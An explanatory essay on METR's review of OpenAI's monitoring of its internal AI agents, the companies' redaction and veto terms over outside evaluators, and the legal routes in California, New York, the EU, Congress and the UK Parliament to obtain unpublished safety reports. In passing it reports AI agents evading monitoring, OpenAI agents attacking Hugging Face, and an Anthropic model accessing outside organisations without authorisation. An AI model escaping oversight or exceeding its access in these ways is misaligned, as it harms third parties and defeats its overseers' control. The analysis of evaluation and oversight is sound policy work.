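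The threat of losing the next review affects the full report and the public summary differently. OpenAI wanted the full report to find faults, so a flattering one would have been useless, and researchers hoping for another invitation had good reason to be blunt. This supports another reply to the critics, that a private report can lead to repairs even if the public never reads it. OpenAI says it has made repairs, though METR has not checked them. A company gains much less from having its faults published, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be mild in the public summary.

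So far OpenAI has not shut METR out. Less than four weeks after the summary appeared, OpenAI announced that it had preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. This is some evidence against the critics' fear, but by then a refusal would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public promises. A company that wanted to punish an evaluator could do it less visibly, by narrowing the scope or answering questions slowly.

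METR's defenders can also point out that it disclosed the terms, including that it lacked a right it had in some other reviews. An evaluator trying to please the company under review could have left that out. The disclosure helps readers be suitably careful because they can see what OpenAI had the power to do, though they can't see whether or how OpenAI used that power.

The best evidence that METR was not simply accommodating OpenAI is that it published findings unwelcome to OpenAI. Reuters's headline, as the Texas station KSEV Radio carried it, included the word "flaws". The summary does not read as though OpenAI dictated it. But outsiders can't compare what METR published with what it would have published under no pressure, and an evaluator that readily reports a bad finding might still hesitate to report a worse one.

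METR also has incentives to be tough. Its value to everyone, including the companies, depends on its credibility, which it would soon lose if it became known for going easy on its hosts. This check works best when outsiders can see the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing evidence and methods makes it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for companies to get away with choosing "overly-friendly" ones. Cotra works for METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, but wrote in a personal capacity. By this reasoning, redactions that hide facts about the company also hide some of what outsiders would need to judge the evaluator.

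The critics' argument is weakest where it infers that METR was gentle because it had a reason to be. There is no public evidence that it was. But rules about independence are usually meant to remove such reasons, without waiting for proof that anyone acted on them. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if the judge would have been fair. The argument is therefore a valid criticism of the July terms, but it does not support an accusation against METR.

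Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts told Reuters was a concern for evaluators' independence. One evaluator can't solve this problem alone, because if METR refuses weak terms, a company can look for another evaluator that will accept them. METR's reputation limits this, since a review by an unknown firm would persuade fewer people. Still, evaluators would be in a much stronger position if several of them publicly refused the same terms.

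### Two promises in September

In a September essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access to AI companies much like an employee's. Reuters quotes him as saying that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 22 September, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

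These promises do not give evaluators full freedom to publish what they like. A company can remove the facts behind an evaluator's conclusions without changing the conclusions or their wording. METR arguably had editorial independence in July, since OpenAI is not known to have altered any conclusion. OpenAI could therefore repeat the July terms and claim, with some justification, to have kept its September promise. Amodei's phrase "key findings" also leaves room for a company to withhold lesser findings, and someone has to decide which findings are key.

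The promises did rule out a company veto over a whole report, since such a veto is editorial control by any ordinary definition. Anthropic had held one over METR's review in March, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had required approval of METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If both companies meant what they said, they had to give up those powers.

### What Reuters found

On 13 October, three weeks after OpenAI's statement, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its main sources were two people familiar with the talks, who spoke anonymously because the matter was private. The sources said both companies still wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish,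 Reuters says*).

The companies' worry about trade secrets is real, but they also had financial reasons to care about what evaluators published. Reuters noted that both were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible share sales to the public. An unflattering safety report costs a company more in that position. The Reuters story doesn't establish that either company wanted to suppress bad news, and a lawyer might ask for much the same clauses whether protecting trade secrets or a share price.

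Anthropic answered that the account did not apply to all of its work. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. Stan writes that Anthropic reserves the power to check and approve reports from firms that are new to its models until those firms know the models better.

That is a large exception to Amodei's promise. A new firm may well misunderstand a model, and Anthropic should have the chance to correct its mistakes, but that doesn't require the power to block a report. A new firm also has the least reputation to protect and the most to gain from a second contract. If Anthropic counts Accenture as new, it can hold back reports by an evaluator it also pays.

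OpenAI answered that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. In June it had approved METR's whole post, so this was a change unless OpenAI was speaking only about evaluators who work inside the company. Neither company denied wanting some control over publication. They mostly addressed how much control they wanted and over whom, which makes the unnamed sources' account easier to believe.

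### METR names its terms

On 14 October, the day after the Reuters story, METR published its approach to risk assessment. Under this policy, METR accepts that a company will withhold some information, as long as METR can describe how this affects its findings. METR later cited the policy as the basis for its right to describe the redactions in its November assessment of Anthropic.

METR asks only to tell readers whether the redactions leave out something important. The company can still remove every fact it considers secret, without giving a reason for each cut or submitting to a neutral referee. A company that refused would usually find it hard to cite trade secrets as the reason, because METR's statement to readers need not contain any.

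Putting the demand in writing also gives METR's negotiators a public policy to point to in later talks. Readers can check each new review against it and ask about any shortfall. Other evaluators can adopt the same terms, which would make it harder for a company to find one that asks for less. The policy doesn't bind any company, though, and METR could still make exceptions.

### Anthropic's terms

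Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR on 15 October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic's offices with access comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. METR had said in March that it wanted to get rid of such vetoes.

Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it would give evaluators deep access to dangerous or commercially sensitive information instead of publishing it, and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

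Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. That is worthwhile, but it would not necessarily inform the public, because an evaluator could know as much as Anthropic's own staff and still have to keep most of it private.

Something close to this happened three weeks later, when METR published its November assessment without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Brinsa criticized the result, saying the public got "the verdict without the evidence". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping such information from rivals, but people who want AI development to slow down might also prefer that it stay secret.

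The terms protected METR's freedom to disagree. In the companion review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold, although the company had publicly said they had not. METR reached this view while working in Anthropic's offices and using free tokens from the company. Disagreement like this is roughly what independence would look like, though good terms and a willing company don't guarantee it.

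### The July terms against the October ones

The July exercise, in which METR had no right to describe redactions, falls short of the policy METR published on 14 October. METR published a summary of the exercise eight days later. This did not breach the policy, because METR and OpenAI had agreed the terms before the exercise began. METR may have written the policy partly because of the terms it accepted at OpenAI, though it has not said so.

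The exercise is harder to compare with what OpenAI told Reuters, which was that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. METR says the July terms gave it no unilateral right to describe such cuts. Both statements can be true. OpenAI may let evaluators mention large cuts whenever they ask, without promising this in the contract. The July contract may also predate the practice that OpenAI described in October. Or there may have been no large cuts, in which case OpenAI's stated practice would not have called for any statement.

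A practice is weaker than a right because a company can abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. An evaluator with a right to speak about redactions can discuss even the worst ones. OpenAI's stated practice also covers only large cuts, and a small cut can matter more. METR's policy is better on this point because it concerns a redaction's effect on the findings, not the amount of text removed.

OpenAI can be excused for not meeting METR's standard in the contract, because METR had not yet published it. That excuse is weaker for what happened in October, because OpenAI could have allowed more than the contract required. It had nine days between the Reuters story and the summary to offer to let METR describe the redactions freely. OpenAI may have offered this, and METR may have decided that nothing needed saying, but neither has said so publicly.

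### Is a trusted evaluator enough?

Cotra defends outside investigations but accepts that evaluators' limited time and redactions of intellectual property make perfect transparency impossible. Even in the Hugging Face report, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thought that a careful reader's interpretation of that report would be "about as good as mine". In Cotra's view, outsiders have to trust that the investigators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

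The July summary requires more trust than Cotra's standard allows. Readers can follow the coverage estimates reasonably well, but they have to take METR's word for how serious the redacted weakness was and how well the published findings represent the rest. Holding the summary to that standard is a little unfair, because METR never presented it as a full public account. Still, the comparison shows that a private exercise can succeed and yet provide little useful public evidence.

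Cotra also argues that publication lets other companies learn from the findings. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. Researchers at AI companies told Cotra that they read rivals' reports for practical help with problems such as monitoring, but the reports seldom go into enough detail. If Rein and Kaufman found a kind of mistake that other companies are also making, a private report would help only OpenAI. It would also keep the findings from scientists outside the industry. Cotra argues that these scientists stand to be harmed if AI escapes human control and have much less to gain than company employees do from moving fast, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.

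Others put less weight on access, including Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside it, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, so her opinion is not entirely disinterested, but her point about repeatable tests is a good one. If a second team can repeat a test, readers can worry less about whether the first team was too friendly to the company. No second team has repeated the July exercise, and the system that Rein and Kaufman tested has since changed.

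Bringing in a second team would require OpenAI's permission, separate access to the code and weeks of staff time. It would be easier for METR to add a sentence about the redactions to the October summary, which it could still do with OpenAI's consent. No known term of the contract prevents OpenAI from agreeing.

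## Can anyone outside the company demand the full report?

Members of the public have no legal right to the 61-page report. OpenAI is a private company, so freedom of information laws don't apply to it. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union don't require companies to publish what reviewers tell them privately in a voluntary review.

The EU's AI Office and committees of the US Congress could probably obtain the report anyway. The AI Office can require companies to provide information, though it would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. There is no public sign that either has asked for the report.

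### California's rule on redactions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, deals directly with redactions in AI safety documents. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers, including OpenAI, that train models using the most computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Roughly, these are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the company's use of outside assessors and the danger that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators'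 involvement.

A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53. It does not cover METR's public summary, because METR published it and the act did not require anyone to do so. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to explain what it had removed, and the five-year rule does not require it to keep the full report.

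If OpenAI removed a paragraph about its monitoring system from its own framework, it would normally have to tell readers what kind of information was missing and why. But when it removed a similar paragraph from METR's account, METR needed OpenAI's consent to tell readers the same thing.

Extending SB 53 to outside reviews would help, but it would not fully replace a right to describe redactions. The act requires a company to justify a redaction, but not to say whether the missing material affects the document's conclusions. The company could also say very little about an unfixed security flaw, since a fuller description might reveal what the redaction was meant to hide.

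State officials may have learned something about the July exercise through a separate reporting requirement. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Rein and Kaufman tested whether internal agents could escape monitoring, so OpenAI might have considered their work part of such an assessment. But the company writes the summary, and the act exempts such summaries from California's public records law.

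California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. While investigating a statement under this rule, the attorney general could use the state's general subpoena powers to seek internal documents, potentially including an outside review. A general wish to know what METR had found would not be enough to justify a subpoena.

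SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer cannot use a contract to stop employees responsible for managing serious safety risks from reporting certain dangers or violations to the attorney general or federal authorities. Rein and Kaufman worked for other organisations, so this protection does not seem to cover them. An OpenAI safety employee who had read the full report might be protected if they reported a serious danger described in it to those authorities, but not if they gave the report to a newspaper.

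### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force during the July exercise. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change much of it to match California's law.

The version New York's legislature first passed would have given the state more access, letting the attorney general or the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions federal law required. The agreed changes moved the law towards California's system, in which developers publish their frameworks and explain redactions. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and will have an AI oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

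Even the stronger version would not have given New York the 61-page report, because the right of access applied only to the company's own protocol. A state that wanted access to voluntary outside reviews would have to name them in its law. Doing so might discourage some companies from commissioning candid reviews, unless the law also required reviews.

### What companies owe the EU's AI Office

The EU has much stronger powers to obtain information. The European Commission's AI Office can now enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. They must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

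Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can request the documentation that companies must keep and any additional information it needs to assess their compliance. The additional information can include documents the company wasn't legally required to write, so a voluntary review could qualify if it was relevant to the company's duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies can be fined for failing to respond or giving incomplete or misleading information.

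Having its headquarters in the United States would give OpenAI little protection. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that "refusing an information request" can lead to a fine even if the company has broken no other rule.

OpenAI would have a better argument that the subject of the report falls outside the AI Act. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Its preamble also suggests that the model rules should not apply to a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Rein and Kaufman examined the monitoring of agents inside OpenAI, some of which may have been running on unreleased models.

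The AI Office could answer that OpenAI also sells many of its models in Europe and has to manage their risks. A report on whether agents running on those models can evade supervision seems relevant to that duty. The Office has a reasonable case for requesting at least the parts about released models, but no court has ruled on how far the exclusions go.

#### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most advanced models. The company can redact the Office's copies only where national security law requires it.

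The public is entitled to much less. A company publishes summaries of these documents only if necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Unlike California law, the code does not require the company to describe what it has removed.

Under the code, a company's report on a model should also include any available reports by independent evaluators who helped test that model, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit. This provision fits the July exercise poorly because Rein and Kaufman tested a monitoring system that covered agents running on several models. OpenAI could also point to the confidentiality terms. The AI Office would have a stronger case if it used its legal power to request information.

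#### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In an interview that week, reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they responded to outside safety recommendations.

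The 61-page report would help answer both questions, and the exercise ended less than two weeks before the first requests. But OpenAI could have described the exercise without attaching the report, and neither side has published the questions or the answers.

Virkkunen did not name the companies in August. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of both companies and asked whether the act covers models that escape from a test.

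The investigation concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews's report that both companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. The AI Office did not have to settle for what the companies were willing to share, whereas an evaluator with no power to demand more usually does.

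Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the requests covered security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen said in a speech on 14 October that the requests also covered external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Virkkunen had described much the same subjects in August, so it is unclear whether the companies received new requests in October or the press was learning who had received the earlier ones.

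More questions followed in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new advanced models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The full report on OpenAI's monitoring would be an obvious document for the Commission to request next.

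If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to respond, according to Euractiv. Fines for breaking the act can reach 3% of annual turnover. The AI Office can also conduct its own evaluation. Lawfare notes that it can appoint independent experts for this and request access to a model, including source code. Those experts would not need an invitation from OpenAI, but their power is to evaluate models, which may not cover everything Rein and Kaufman could see.

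None of this would necessarily inform the public. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information obtained under the act. Someone in the EU could request a copy under the separate law on access to EU documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Most likely, a few more officials would read the report and could act on it, but METR's readers would learn nothing new.

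### The White House Accord

The American federal approach relies on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to hypothetical systems far more capable than people.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the White House had set deadlines for some of the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

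The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, so it is hard to know what the auditors will check. An audit of OpenAI's internal controls could well include its agent monitoring. The auditor would then have good reason to ask for the 61-page report, and OpenAI could provide it in confidence. But OpenAI will choose the auditor, and its voluntary promise to hire one does not clearly oblige it to hand over every document the auditor wants.

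There is no publicly known commitment to publish the audit results. The January standards could still address this, for instance by requiring a public statement of whether the company withheld anything important from the auditor. If the standards cover only companies' internal practices, the auditors could end up in much the same position as METR in July, with extensive access but little right to share what they learned.

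### Congress and the courts

A congressional committee could demand the report without a new law. Committees can subpoena documents for legitimate legislative purposes, and Congress could plainly legislate on the safety of advanced AI. OpenAI could not defeat a valid subpoena just by showing that its contract with METR made the report confidential. Trade secrets are not automatically protected from Congress either, although committees often agree to limit who may read them.

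A congressional subpoena may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, because the majority on a committee generally controls its subpoenas. Democrats won the November elections partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter. A company that resists a subpoena can still delay disclosure through negotiation or litigation, sometimes until the committee loses interest or the membership of Congress changes.

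Congress could also do more with the report than the AI Office could. A committee can publish evidence over a company's objections, and the Constitution protects its members from lawsuits over their legislative acts. Publishing the report would be a serious risk if it still contained details of an unfixed weakness. A responsible committee might read the full text privately and publish only a description of what mattered, much as METR could have done if it had had the right to describe redactions.

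Someone suing OpenAI could also request the report during discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents. Bot Mutiny refers to a lawsuit involving Hugging Face, and a report on OpenAI's monitoring that July might be relevant to it. A judge would probably restrict who could read the report, and the public might see only the passages that entered the open court record.

### A British committee asks Anthropic

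The British Parliament has already tried to obtain the unredacted version of METR's November assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Unlike in July, METR was free to say that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative.

The request came from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Liam Byrne. The committee had been examining AI safety for some time. In September, its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions for a hearing on 13 October, including whether the law should require pre-release safety testing of models, which is voluntary in the UK.

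Byrne wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Byrne asked for the full assessment, or for the missing material in some other form, by 4 December. Byrne also wanted to know the basis for each redaction.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. In a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this general reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked for them to be addressed one by one. White accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

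Anyone who wants AI development to slow down has some reason to accept that argument. White also agreed that METR's findings were serious and pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had called for AI companies to slow down. But the danger White described would arise only if other developers got the information, and the letter did not explain why the committee could not read it privately.

In a reply the same day, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee doing essential scrutiny. Byrne argued that MPs need evidence to judge the risks to the country and their constituents, and that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public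 safety. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The offer of confidentiality answers much of Anthropic's stated objection, but every extra reader still increases the chance of a leak. MPs also have no particular expertise in protecting technical secrets from foreign governments or rival companies. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report on its premises. It already trusted METR's staff with the same material, so it would have to decide whether it can also trust a few people who answer to voters.

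#### What the committee can do next

Byrne's letters are requests, but the House of Commons has also given the committee the power to send for "persons, papers and records", which means it can order someone in the UK to attend or produce documents. If they refuse, the committee can report the matter to the House, which can find them in contempt.

The penalties are weak in practice. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist who had refused to appear before a committee, and Cummings became the prime minister's chief adviser a few months later. The committee also cannot compel people outside the UK. It could summon White, but Anthropic could reply that the unredacted assessment is in California and that White has no authority to release it.

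The power can still work in unusual circumstances, as it did in 2018. A Commons committee investigating Facebook learned that Ted Kramer, the head of an American software company, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit. A Californian court had ordered the parties to keep them sealed. The committee sent a parliamentary officer to Kramer's hotel, obtained the documents and published about 250 pages of them.

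The Facebook case gives companies some reason to worry that a promise of confidentiality may not hold, because a committee normally decides for itself whether to publish evidence it has received. A committee would find it hard to get the 61-page report the same way. Rein and Kaufman worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed on its premises, so neither is likely to have a copy with them if they visit London.

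The committee is not known to have asked OpenAI for that report. OpenAI could refuse for much the same commercial reasons as Anthropic, and would have a stronger security argument because the report describes ways around its safeguards. METR's statement about the missing evidence gave the committee a specific reason to write to Anthropic and described what to ask for. Byrne would have had less information to support a request to OpenAI, because under the July terms METR could not have given MPs similar details about OpenAI's redactions unless OpenAI agreed.
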